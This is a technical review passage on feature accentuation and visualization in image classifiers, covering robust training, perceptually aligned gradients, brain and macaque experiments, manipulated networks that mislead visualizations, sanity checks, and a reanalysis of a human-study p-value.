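Recognizable edits can also expose a bad classifier. Santurkar and colleagues trained one network to tell horses from zebras while capping the change to each pixel instead of the total distance. Its edits did not turn zebras into plausible horses, but they helped explain the classifier, which appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky.

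### Changes that stay among natural images

The texture example assumes that the patterns an attack can easily reverse are also the ones that look like noise. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives a more general account, which treats natural images as a thin, curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel combinations. If a small change to a photograph of an iguana stays on this surface, the result is another plausible photograph, perhaps with the head slightly turned. A change that leaves the surface adds something like speckle.

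At any photograph, the gradient splits into a part g_on along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it. Suppose a program adds faint random noise to the photograph, with standard deviation σ. The mean squared change in the response is σ²‖g‖². If the program keeps only the part of the noise that leaves the surface, the mean squared change is σ²‖g_off‖². The ratio of the two is

‖g_off‖²/‖g‖².

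This ratio measures the network's relative sensitivity to off-manifold noise, and it is also the share of the gradient's energy that points off the manifold. So for small changes, a network is mostly insensitive to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

If g_on has size 1 and g_off has size 3, 90% of the gradient's energy is off the manifold, and so is 90% of the energy of a small edit under a pixel penalty. If training reduces g_off to 0.5 and leaves g_on unchanged, the share drops to 20%, so the edit under the same penalty consists mostly of plausible variation.

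Adversarial training reduces the part of the gradient that points off the manifold and spares the part along it, even though its formula treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a related method that adds λ‖g‖² to the training loss. The training photographs lie on the manifold, so the network needs some slope along it to tell the classes apart. Slope in other directions doesn't help classify those photographs, so training can remove it without raising the classification loss.

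In a linear model with a penalty on its weights, the best weights are provably a weighted sum of the training images, so a pixel pattern that never occurs in those images has a weight of exactly zero. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this for deep networks, where their evidence is experimental.

They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, with several kinds of robust training at many strengths. To estimate the manifold, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The results fell into three ranges:

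- With little robust training, the networks were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than along it, and their gradients did not look meaningful.
- With more, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. The gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images.
- With too much, sensitivity along the manifold fell as well. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less meaningful again.

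Gradients also improved with robustness on ImageNet, and the later decline appeared on a version of it reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Picking the most robust network available therefore won't necessarily give the most readable edits.

Both measurements are indirect. An autoencoder tends to lose fine detail, so some of what the experiment counts as off-manifold may be ordinary high-frequency content, including some that real photographs contain. Srinivas and colleagues scored how similar the gradients were using AlexNet activations, which agree well with people's judgements of similarity but can't replace them.

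They also predict that a good classifier's gradient should be small wherever the image carries no information about the class. To test this, they added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distraction. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust network. In an accentuation, this lower sensitivity should reduce the background changes that a pixel penalty allows. It won't remove them if the background is informative, which is often the case with a thousand classes. Branches and leaves, for example, may be real evidence for "iguana".

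### The same predicted effect from a visible and an invisible change

Standard and robust networks can predict brain activity about equally well. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, predicted responses in brain regions selective for faces, bodies and scenes by fitting weighted sums of network activations to brain scans of four people looking at photographs. They used 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50.

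The first tests limited the image change to the same Euclidean distance for every network: 5, or about 3 grey levels per value. People in a pilot test did not notice changes of this size. The standard networks' predictions still shifted a great deal. For one photograph of a face, the predicted response of the face region moved to the far end of its range. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. The robust networks' predictions moved much less. Repeating the tests with a cap of 3/255 on each value gave similar results.

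The changes were of little use to a viewer because those from standard networks were uninterpretable noise and those from robust networks were too weak to shift the response much.

McNeal and Ratan Murty then reversed the test by fixing the size of the shift in the predicted response and letting the distance vary. In the linear approximation, a shift of 1 needs a distance of 1/‖g‖. In an invented example, a standard network's gradient has size 2, so the distance is 0.5, or a third of a grey level per value. A robust network's gradient has size 0.1, so the distance is 10, or nearly 7 grey levels per value. A standard network can therefore reach the target shift without visibly changing the image.

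With a robust ResNet-50, edits for the face region made photographs look either more or less like faces. Edits that raised the scene region's predicted response turned people into parts of the background, and edits for the body region emphasized or removed body parts. With BLIP2 and a CLIP version of ResNet-50, neither of which was trained for robustness, the photographs looked unchanged. BLIP2 was the most robust of the standard networks, so moderate robustness was evidently not enough to produce visible changes.

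The second test matches the changes by effect but lets their size differ, so it can't show whether a standard network's change would look meaningful if it were as large as the robust network's. Satkiewicz and colleagues' experiment is more informative here. Their plain gradient steps visibly changed photographs on standard networks, and most of those changes looked noisy. McNeal and Ratan Murty's viewers would learn nothing from the standard edits because the edits are small, but magnifying them would probably not have helped much.

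The standard networks also differed from one another. A change made for one had little effect on the others, and the directions to which any two were most sensitive were almost unrelated. Changes made for robust networks transferred better, especially to other robust networks. If the standard networks' directions differ this much, most of these networks must be wrong about which directions the brain is most sensitive to. But McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't scan people viewing the edited images, so their study doesn't directly test which networks are right.

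### Showing the edits to macaques

Prince and colleagues did make that test in two macaques, recording from face-selective parts of inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. For each recording site, they fitted two models to the responses to 800 natural photographs, one using a standard ResNet-50 and the other a robust one. At many sites, the two models explained almost the same share of the variation in responses to new photographs.

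In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) then chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey and made the accentuations described earlier. They made 11 from each of ten photographs, for a total of 110 images for each site and network. Each monkey saw the images the following day, under the same recording conditions.

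The table repeats the average correlations between intended and measured responses and adds, in brackets, their standard deviation over the five sites.

| Animal | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

A correlation of 0.855 means that a straight line accounts for about 73% of the variation in the measured responses, compared with about 22% for a correlation of 0.470. The robust network's edits emphasized whole contours, such as the curve of a face, rather than textures.

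Some of the robust network's advantage may come from larger edits. As in the brain-scan study, a robust network needs a bigger change to reach the same predicted response, and a neuron is more likely to react to a bigger change. The published abstracts don't give the pixel distances, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from edit size.

In a second test, Prince and colleagues made "controversial" images, for which either the standard or the robust model predicted a high response and the other predicted a low one. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Wang (2025) reports in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* that the neurons were suppressed by images for which the standard model predicted excitation and the robust model predicted suppression, and were excited by images for which the predictions were reversed.

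Edit size could matter here too. A faint pattern may be enough to produce a high predicted response in the standard model, while the robust model requires a visible change, and the neuron would respond to the visible part. The standard model was still wrong, because it predicted that the faint pattern would drive the neuron strongly, and the pattern didn't.

The result held beyond one pair of networks in the later experiment, which used ten networks and five macaques. Wang reports recordings from the front of inferotemporal cortex and from two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well, but only the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

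A similar effect occurs in hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, synthesized sounds for which standard and robust models of human auditory cortex made different predictions. The robust model predicted brain responses to these sounds substantially better in every region they tested. No difference appeared with natural sounds.

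### How a good predictor can be a poor guide to synthesis

Two models can predict similar responses to natural photographs yet fail very differently when used to edit one. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains this with linear regression. A fitted model predicts a response as w · x, where x lists the features of an image and w their weights. Synthesis moves the image along w. Natural images vary a lot in some features and hardly at all in others, particularly those at high spatial frequencies. A feature that hardly varies contributes little to any prediction, so the data barely constrain its weight.

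A hypothetical example with two features shows the effect. A neuron responds to a coarse feature with a true weight of 1 and ignores a fine one. Across natural photographs, the coarse feature has a standard deviation of 10 and the fine one 0.1. Random noise in the recordings also has a standard deviation of 10. In ordinary regression with n photographs, the typical error in a weight is the noise's standard deviation divided by the product of √n and the feature's standard deviation. The table uses 800 photographs, as in the macaque experiment.

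| | Coarse feature | Fine feature |
|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 0 |
| Typical error in the fitted weight | 0.035 | 3.5 |
| Fitted weight in this example | 1 | 3 |
| Typical contribution to a prediction | 10 | 0.3 |
| Change after moving the image 10 units along w | 3.2 | 9.5 |

The fitted weight of 3 is badly wrong, but it does almost no harm to prediction on new photographs, where the predictions still correlate at more than 0.999 with the neuron's noise-free response. In synthesis, however, a move of 10 units raises the model's predicted response by about 32 and the real neuron's response by only 3.2. The move also changes the fine feature by 95 times its natural standard deviation, which would appear in a picture as conspicuous high-frequency noise.

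Wang and colleagues report that some models can't drive neurons with their own images but can still predict which images from other models will work. The example also fits this finding, which would otherwise be hard to explain. If a better model raises only the coarse feature, by 5, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 5, because its wrong weight has no effect unless the fine feature changes.

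Regression can often make similar predictions with different weights. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, fitted one AlexNet layer to a face-selective brain region in two ways, and both fits predicted new responses about equally well. For each fit, they switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights and measured how much AlexNet's accuracy dropped on each ImageNet class. The two sets of accuracy drops correlated at only 0.149, so the fits relied on quite different parts of the layer.

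Penalizing large weights, as ridge regression does, ought to help. For uncorrelated features, ridge regression multiplies each ordinary weight by

nv/(nv + α),

where v is the feature's variance and α the strength of the penalty. With α = 800, the coarse weight in the example keeps 99% of its size and the fine weight only 1%, which cures the problem. With α = 0.8, the fine weight keeps 91%. But researchers commonly choose α by how well the model predicts held-out photographs, as McNeal and Ratan Murty did, and on that test the two settings are almost indistinguishable.

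This also reconciles the theory with Srinivas and colleagues' argument about linear models, which shows that a penalized model gives no weight to patterns that never occur in the data. Wang and colleagues address patterns that occur so faintly that the wrong weight goes unnoticed.

The theory doesn't yet explain why robust networks do better. In the macaque experiments, researchers fitted both networks in the same way, so errors in the fitted weights can't fully explain the difference. In the experiment Wang described in 2025, the fitting used principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of activations that vary most. Unless the researchers kept nearly all the components, this should have removed many of the poorly constrained weights. The robust network still controlled the neurons more precisely.

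The rest of the difference probably arises inside the networks, before the fitted weights are applied. To turn w into a change in the pixels, the program passes it back through the network's layers. If a standard network amplifies a faint stripe pattern by 4 and a robust one multiplies it by 0.1, the same error in w produces a pixel gradient 40 times as large for the standard network. This argument isn't in Wang and colleagues' abstract, and nobody appears to have measured how much of the noise comes from each source.

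### Is the noise a mistake or a finding?

A noisy accentuation may mean that the method has failed, or that it has worked and the network really does respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. The macaque results seem to favour the first explanation, but they concern neurons. The noise was a false prediction about the neuron, but it did raise the fitted model's response and so correctly showed what that model responds to.

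When the feature is one of the network's own logits, optimization uses the network's actual response rather than a prediction of a neuron's response, which could be wrong. If adding speckle to the iguana raises the "terrapin" logit, then InceptionV1 responds to that speckle. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* similarly describes adversarial attacks as a precise probe of the features that drive a network's predictions. It describes these features as very good predictors of image labels, but brittle and unlike those that people use. If so, a constraint that hides them would also hide part of how the network classifies images.

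But a network can be sensitive to a pattern that explains little of its response to real photographs. In the two-feature example, the fitted model is three times as sensitive to the fine feature as to the coarse one. Yet the fine feature accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in the model's predictions, because it hardly varies in photographs. An edit along w would mostly change the fine feature, so it would correctly show what could change the model's output but give a misleading impression of what usually does.

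For accentuation, this distinction favours treating the noise as a fault, at least when the speckle was not in the original photograph. The user wants to know what in the iguana photograph raised "terrapin", and a pattern that the optimizer added can't be the answer. Someone who wants to know how to fool the network, or how far to trust it, should keep the noise. A faint texture that is in the photograph and that the network relies on is harder to judge, because it would look like noise to a viewer. Both a robust network and a strong preference for low frequencies would suppress it.

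### What a robust network's edits explain

Replacing InceptionV1 with a robust ResNet-50 would probably give a more convincing terrapin, but the picture would show what raises the robust network's "terrapin" logit, not InceptionV1's. The robust network has different weights and may not have scored the iguana as at all like a terrapin. Even when the architecture stays the same, as in the macaque experiments, robust training can change the edits from textures to contours. An explanation of the standard network should reveal its reliance on fur or hair.

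A user could also pass the robust network's edit through InceptionV1 to see whether its "terrapin" logit rises. This is worth doing, but a rise proves little about what InceptionV1 had detected in the iguana, because a clear picture of a turtle should raise that logit in any competent classifier.

A recognizable edit does not mean that the robust network processes images the way people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites studies in which robust networks still made different errors from people, and evidence that these networks may not use human-like features unless researchers explicitly train them to.

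Neuroscientists can legitimately replace the network because they want to explain the neuron. The network is only a model of that neuron, and they can use recordings to determine which model is better. Someone explaining InceptionV1 cannot replace it, and has to get a readable picture from it by choosing the penalty, coordinates and transformations.

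## Whether a natural-looking result explains the network

Anyone can judge whether an accentuation looks natural, even without knowing the network. To check whether the network processes it much as it processes photographs, a researcher has to compare activations. Testing whether it helps people predict how the network will respond to new images requires an experiment with people.

Success on one of these doesn't guarantee success on the others. If λ is so high that the iguana photograph never changes, the result looks natural and the network processes it exactly as it processes the photograph, but the result explains nothing about the network.

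### Networks built to give misleading pictures

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a picture optimized from noise can have nothing to do with how a network handles photographs, by building networks for which this is true.

Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The researchers attached a classifier E to the network's input and trained it to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of a noise-seeded optimization. A new unit A then copies F when E is 1 and D when E is 0. In effect,

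A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large constant. If D = 7, F = 2 and k = 100, A is 2 for a photograph and 7 for a synthetic image. The unit detects feathers in photographs, but anyone who optimizes an image for it gets a donut. When the researchers gave every unit in InceptionV1's last layer this treatment, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This trick should work less well against accentuation. The run starts from a real photograph, and E has to output 1 for real photographs or the network would malfunction on ordinary input. The first steps therefore follow the feather unit's gradient, and the donut can appear only if later edits change E's output. Geirhos and colleagues didn't test runs that start from photographs, so this is an inference from the design.

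Their second trick is a bigger threat. In a ResNet-50 layer, they added units that output zero unless a response exceeds any that photographs produce. All 512 units in the layer then gave nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change. An accentuation with a low λ could cross the same threshold.

Optimized images can produce responses far above the natural range even when nobody has tampered with the network. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimized images for a model that predicts brain activity. For one of them, the predicted response of a face-selective brain region was about four times as high as for a portrait photograph. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. An accentuation's final response is easy to compare with the highest response in a large set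 of photographs. If it is much higher, the accentuation may depend on behaviour that no photograph triggers.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

Most networks contain no deliberate traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for ordinary networks. If an image optimized for "cat" explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do, in the middle layers as well as the final ones.

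For each layer of InceptionV1, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a picture optimized for a class and those for photographs of that class. They rescaled it so that two photographs of different classes scored 0 and two of the same class scored 1. For example, if the raw correlations are 0.10 for different classes, 0.30 for the same class and 0.12 for the optimized picture, the picture scores (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

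The optimized pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In many layers, cat photographs were no more similar to a "cat" picture than to photographs of pizza. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful picture may differ from photographs in low-level features, but they don't accept differences in layers that detect parts of objects. They conclude that these pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images.

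*Feature Accentuation* responds to this critique with a similar test. Hamblin and colleagues took 1,751 photographs that InceptionV1 had classified correctly, from 50 random ImageNet classes. They accentuated each photograph towards its own class at λ = 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, with the penalty in mixed3a. In each layer, they computed the Pearson correlation between an accentuation's activations and those of the other photographs in its class. They left out the accentuation's own seed photograph, which would have given a trivially high correlation. For comparison, they also correlated the activations of the photographs in each class with one another.

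The accentuations did far better than pictures optimized from noise. At moderate values of λ, they correlated more strongly with the photographs, on average, than the photographs did with each other. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "super-natural". This result needs an explanation because Geirhos and colleagues had treated the similarity between photographs of one class as the upper bound for a good picture.

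### Why an edited photograph can score higher than a real one

A simple model of averages predicts super-natural scores. Suppose that, after centring, a photograph's activations in some layer are the sum of a class part, shared by all photographs of the class, and an individual part, unrelated from one photograph to the next. If the class part makes up a quarter of the squared length, the activations of two photographs from the class have a correlation of 0.25. The table shows what happens when an edit strengthens only the class part.

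| Strength of the class part | Correlation with other photographs of the class |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.25 |
| Doubled | 0.38 |
| Five times as strong | 0.47 |
| Class part alone | 0.50 |

In this model, individual photographs always correlate more strongly with the class average than with one another, because the square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself. Similarly, a composite of a hundred faces resembles each face more than the faces resemble one another, although nobody has the composite face. A super-natural score therefore suggests that the edit pushed the photograph towards a typical member of its class, which isn't very surprising because the objective was to raise the class logit.

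The score is still informative, because pictures optimized from noise also raise the class logit and yet fail in the middle layers. The accentuations must have avoided a large amount of activity unlike that of photographs. But an image can produce quite a lot of such activity and still pass the test. In the model, suppose the edit lengthens the class part from 1 to 2 and also adds activity of length 2 that is unrelated to any photograph. The correlation is then 0.30, still higher than the 0.25 between real photographs. The unrelated activity must reach length 3, three times what the class part gained, to bring the score back down to 0.25.

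How much of the result comes from the penalty depends on the layer. Up to mixed3a, the penalty directly limits how far the activations can move from those of a real photograph, so it largely accounts for good scores there. An unchanged photograph would match the natural baseline in every layer. Consistent with this, Hamblin and colleagues found that strong penalties gave excellent scores in the early layers and poorer ones later, where a photograph that can hardly change has little chance to become more typical. Near the end of the network, optimizing the logit directly moves the activations towards the class. The layers in between are the most informative, because neither the penalty nor the logit controls them directly.

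An adversarial control that optimizes the same photographs in pixel coordinates would make the test more convincing. Faint noise that changes the early layers only slightly but strengthens the class in later layers might also get a high score. If it did, the test couldn't distinguish a visible explanation from an adversarial change too faint to see. Hamblin and colleagues compared penalty layers, but they don't report path scores for pixel coordinates.

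The other run would use targets like "terrapin". In the published test, each photograph moved towards the class the network had already correctly assigned it. The method is most useful for less obvious questions, such as why an iguana raised the logit for a turtle, and we can't assume that the edits made to answer them also follow natural paths.

An accentuation that is typical of its class may even be a worse explanation of the individual photograph. Hamblin and colleagues also correlated each accentuation with its own seed, and the correlation rose with λ. But they note that the accentuations with high class scores didn't closely match the seed's activations and instead used "pathways that exist in other images". A user who wants to know what the network detected in a particular photograph of an iguana could therefore get an edit that activates the network more like other iguanas do.

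A correlation also misses some differences. If every activation doubles, the correlation is still exactly 1, and in a layer with many thousands of activations, a few dozen unusual ones barely affect it. The correlation doesn't show which units caused others to activate, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in a late layer can arise along different paths. They describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, so failing it is stronger evidence against a method than passing it is in favour.

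### Replacing the trained weights with random ones

Another minimal requirement is that an explanation should change when the network does. In one test for heatmaps, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and check whether the heatmap changes. Several popular methods fail because their heatmaps hardly change.

Hamblin and colleagues ran this test on the junco photograph mentioned earlier, which stopped changing once enough layers were random. The targets were the four logits that the photograph excited most in the trained network, all for bird classes. Each edit moved the photograph towards its target bird when the network had its trained weights, but towards what looked like a random target when some layers had random weights.

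Accentuation passes the test, since its pictures depend on the learned weights. This is reassuring, but the evidence is one photograph judged by eye. The test is also not very demanding, because adversarial noise depends on the weights too and would presumably pass.

The last pictures in the series show that a natural look can be misleading. A heavily randomized network, which had lost most of what it learned about birds, still produced an intact photograph of a junco. Anyone who ranked the pictures by how natural they looked would put that photograph first.

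### The school bus in the iguana

Hamblin and colleagues show that people can be wrong in both directions when they read an accentuation, as they naturally do, as showing what was already there. On this reading, if an iguana's head turns into a turtle's head, the network must have detected something turtle-like in the iguana's head.

The iguana photograph strongly suppressed the "school bus" logit, yet accentuating that logit still turned the picture towards a bus, so a large edit can mean that the feature was absent from the original. An unchanged picture can mean that the feature was already fully present, because a photograph at a local peak for a feature doesn't change.

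Gradient ascent follows the slope of the network's response, but the user wants to know the response's level. Suppose the "school bus" logit is −3 for the iguana photograph and rises by 2 for each unit of change to the image, while for a photograph of a bus it is 15 and doesn't rise at all. Optimization would change the iguana photograph dramatically and leave the other as it was, although only the other contains a bus. Making the edit look more natural doesn't correct this, and a realistic bus is arguably worse than a noisy one because the viewer has less reason to doubt it.

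To address this, Hamblin and colleagues use the opacity mask described with the complete run. It hides regions whose heatmap value in the original photograph is below P₁ and fully shows those above P₂, with opacity rising evenly in between. P₁ and P₂ are percentiles of the heatmap values from many photographs. The table compares this mask with the usual scaling, which sets the strongest region in every photograph to full strength. The table's values are invented, with P₁ = 4 and P₂ = 12.

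| Photograph | Highest value for "school bus" | Opacity, scaled within the photograph | Opacity, scaled across photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iguana | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Street with a partly hidden bus | 10 | 100% | 75% |
| Bus in close-up | 16 | 100% | 100% |

The usual scaling would show the bus painted into the iguana at full strength, but the pooled scaling hides it. The mask also helps with photographs that don't change. The feature may already be at its peak in a region that is visible but unedited, while a region that is hidden and edited contains something the optimizer painted in.

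The right choice of P₁ depends on how common the feature's target is. Suppose the pool contains equal numbers of photographs from 1,000 classes, and buses fill the bus photographs and appear nowhere else. Buses then cover 0.1% of the pooled regions. If P₁ is the 90th percentile, the mask at least partly reveals 10% of all regions, so at least 99% of those regions contain no bus. For a class this rare, P₁ would have to be near the 99.9th percentile, while features that respond to common textures could use a much lower one. Hamblin and colleagues leave both percentiles to the user.

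The mask is also only as reliable as the heatmap behind it, and it shows only where the evidence was. Suppose the iguana's head really did raise the "terrapin" score, and the optimizer draws a turtle's beak on it. The mask will correctly show the head, but we can't tell from it whether the network responded to something beak-like or to something else, such as the skin.

Misclassified photographs avoid part of the problem, because the network already gives the wrong class a high score. In one of Hamblin and colleagues' examples, InceptionV1 labelled a barber shop as a truck, and the accentuation suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of the truck. In another example, it labelled an archery scene as a chainsaw, apparently because orange-tipped arrows looked like the handle and their grey shafts looked like the blade.

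These readings are plausible, and covering parts of the original photograph would be a simple way to test them. If the curtain is responsible, covering it should lower the "truck" logit more than covering an equally large piece of wall. Running such a test is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use optimized pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a conclusion about it.

### What a maximum can tell a person

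An explanation is useful if it helps people predict the network's behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues proved a limit on how much images that maximize an unknown function can help people predict what that function does.

Suppose someone knows only the images that give a unit its lowest and highest responses, say 0 and 10. Guessing 5 for every other image is never off by more than 5. Their theorem shows that no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if the person knows that the function is a neural network.

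The proof compares two functions along a line from the lowest image to the highest. One stays at 0 until halfway and then climbs to 10, while the other climbs to 10 by halfway and stays there. Both have the same lowest and highest images, so nobody can tell them apart from those two images, even though halfway along the line one gives 0 and the other gives 10.

The theorem doesn't apply directly, because it concerns the highest and lowest points over all images and an accentuation is only a nearby peak. But the same difficulty arises if a user sees only the photograph and the finished edit. Showing the images and responses from several steps of the run, or from several values of λ, would distinguish the two functions in the proof, though it would cover only one route away from the photograph.

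The result is also a worst case, so it doesn't mean that people must fail on the units of trained networks. Experiments show that they can do better than chance. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw reference images for a channel and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Pictures optimized from noise helped, but photographs that strongly activate the channel helped more, so a new kind of picture has to outperform such photographs.

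### The test with 50 neurons

Hamblin and colleagues compared accentuations with strongly activating photographs, which they call dataset examples, on questions meant to favour a local explanation. They prepared one question for each of 50 randomly chosen units in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer.

1. The dataset example was the image crop that activated the unit most in the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs.
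2. The target was another crop that activated the unit strongly, among the top 1,000 of 2.45 million recorded activations. From these, the researchers took the crop whose activations in mixed4e were least similar to those of the dataset example. It therefore probably excited the unit for a different reason.
3. The accentuation started from the target and raised the unit's response, with λ = 0.1.
4. The wrong answer was the crop most similar to the target among those that left the unit at zero.
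5. The right answer was the crop that activated the unit most among those about equally similar to the target.

Participants had to say which of the last two crops would activate the unit more. Both were about equally similar to the target, so general resemblance was little help. One group saw accentuations as explanations, one saw dataset examples, and a control group saw no explanation. The paper reports 298 participants after exclusions, but its three group sizes add up to 293.

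| Explanation | Participants | Correct answers | Printed standard error | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Dataset example | 97 | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuation | 98 | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The last column adds up to 53, presumably because of ties. Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuations gave better results on average across features (two-sample t-test, p = .021). If the explanations worked equally well, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

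That p-value doesn't fit the printed standard errors. Accentuations beat dataset examples by 2.5 percentage points. Both scores have standard errors of about 5, so the standard error of the difference is about 7.1, which would give p ≈ .72. Even the 8.1-point gap between accentuations and no explanation would give only p ≈ .25.

The printed errors exactly match √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of people in the group. This formula is right when each person answers one question. But participants must have answered several questions, possibly all 50, because the researchers excluded people whose accuracy was more than three standard deviations from their group's average. With one answer each, everyone would score 0% or 100%. In a group averaging near 50%, neither score is much more than one standard deviation from the average, so the rule would exclude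 no one.

If participants did answer all 50, treating every answer as independent would give p ≈ .013 for accentuations against dataset examples, which is closer to .021 but doesn't match it. A t-test could also treat each participant's score, or each unit's accuracy, as one observation. The paper doesn't specify which it used, or whether it compared accentuations with dataset examples or with no explanation. The table shows how much the observations would have to vary to give p = .021 in each case, assuming 50 answers per person.

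| Comparison | One observation | Standard deviation needed | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dataset examples | A participant's score | 7.5 points | Yes, since chance alone gives about 7 |
| With dataset examples | A unit's accuracy | 5.3 points | Hardly, since chance alone gives about 5 and some questions must be harder than others |
| With no explanation | A participant's score | 24 points | No, far too much variation |
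| With no explanation | A unit's accuracy | 17 points | Yes |

Two readings of the test are plausible, and they support different conclusions. If it compared participants' scores for accentuations with those for dataset examples, accentuations probably have a small advantage on these 50 questions. That wouldn't show an advantage on other units, because the test would ignore how much the benefit varies between units.

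The phrase "across features" better suits a test that compared units with no explanation. If that was the test, it shows that accentuations help, but not that they beat dataset examples. With the same variation between units, a difference of 2.5 points would give p ≈ .47. The raw answers would settle the matter, ideally with an analysis that allows for differences between people and between units.

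The number of units for which each condition was best adds little evidence. If explanations made no difference, each condition would be best for about 17 or 18 units, and a count of 22 wouldn't be unusual. Having no explanation was best for more units than having a dataset example.

The experiment is still the most relevant evidence on whether accentuations help people, because it tests participants on new images and uses photographs that activate the unit for atypical reasons. But the benefit is probably modest, since participants with accentuations still got about 42% of the questions wrong. All of the accentuations used the same constraints, so the study can't show that more natural-looking edits help people more.

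### When staying natural hides the answer

Making an image look natural can conflict with making it faithful to the network. Hamblin and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images don't automatically make good explanations, and that exposing a spurious feature may require moving away from the original photograph, which their method penalizes. Fel and colleagues say much the same about the fixed spectrum in their own method, MACO.

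The conflict doesn't affect every spurious feature. If a network has learned to recognize iguanas partly from the leaves around them, strengthening the leaves in a photograph can look natural. The penalty may still suppress this edit because it is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharpening the scales raises the "iguana" logit by 3 and moves the image 20 units in the penalized layer, while filling the background with leaves raises the logit by 8 and moves the image 100 units.

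| λ | Net gain from sharper scales | Net gain from more leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.02 | 2.6 | 6 |

At λ = 0.1, the picture suggests that the network relies on the scales, although it responds more strongly to the leaves. At λ = 0.02, the picture suggests that it relies more on the leaves. A single natural-looking accentuation would not show this difference, so it is safer to publish a series of results at different values of λ, including some that look too loose. The loose results need the most caution because an unrelated school bus also appears most easily in them.

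Spurious features that look like noise are harder to recover. Frequency weights, random crops and an early-layer penalty can all suppress a fine camera pattern, and changing λ won't restore it if it can barely grow in the chosen coordinates. A user who suspects such a feature should also optimize the pixels directly, without trying to make the result attractive, and check whether the added pattern occurs in real photographs.

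VITAL takes the preference for natural images further by matching the statistics of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues say that generative models might make its pictures even more realistic, but warn that the models could add content of their own and make the pictures less faithful to the network.

Their main study also shows how easily an evaluation can favor pictures for their appearance. The 58 participants rated how well a picture fitted a given word, rated how well it matched photographs that activate a neuron, or described it in their own words. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the word introduces a bias. The tasks all measure whether people recognize what the picture is meant to show. A picture could do well on all three even if the network relied on something the picture left out. The smaller study, in which people predicted responses to altered images, is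 more relevant to whether a picture explains the network.

Some recent work replaces the human participants with AI models. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), one model describes what a neuron responds to, and a simulator uses that description to predict the neuron's activation in each part of an image. More accurate predictions give the description a higher score. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a similar procedure for features of a vision network, with the same language model as explainer and simulator. This makes it practical to test thousands of features, and an attractive picture doesn't raise the score unless it improves the predictions.

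Testing accentuation this way would require a model that sees the images. In the 2026 example, the explainer gets only short captions and activation scores. A patch described as a blue and white sky and one described as a green leaf both score 6, while two patches of bird feathers score 3. If the feature responds to a particular texture or edge that the sky and the leaf share, the captions omit it, and that is the kind of detail accentuation is meant to show. A model's success would also not prove that people can learn the same thing from the picture.

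In the macaque experiments, the fitted model predicted how a neuron would respond to each accentuated photograph, and the recordings showed whether it was right. To test whether an accentuation explains InceptionV1, a person would have to make the predictions. They could study the iguana and its "terrapin" edit, then predict which changes to the original photograph, such as covering the head or smoothing the skin, would lower the logit. Running the network on the changed photographs would immediately show whether they were right. Repeating the test with edits made under different constraints would show directly whether the more natural-looking ones explain more.
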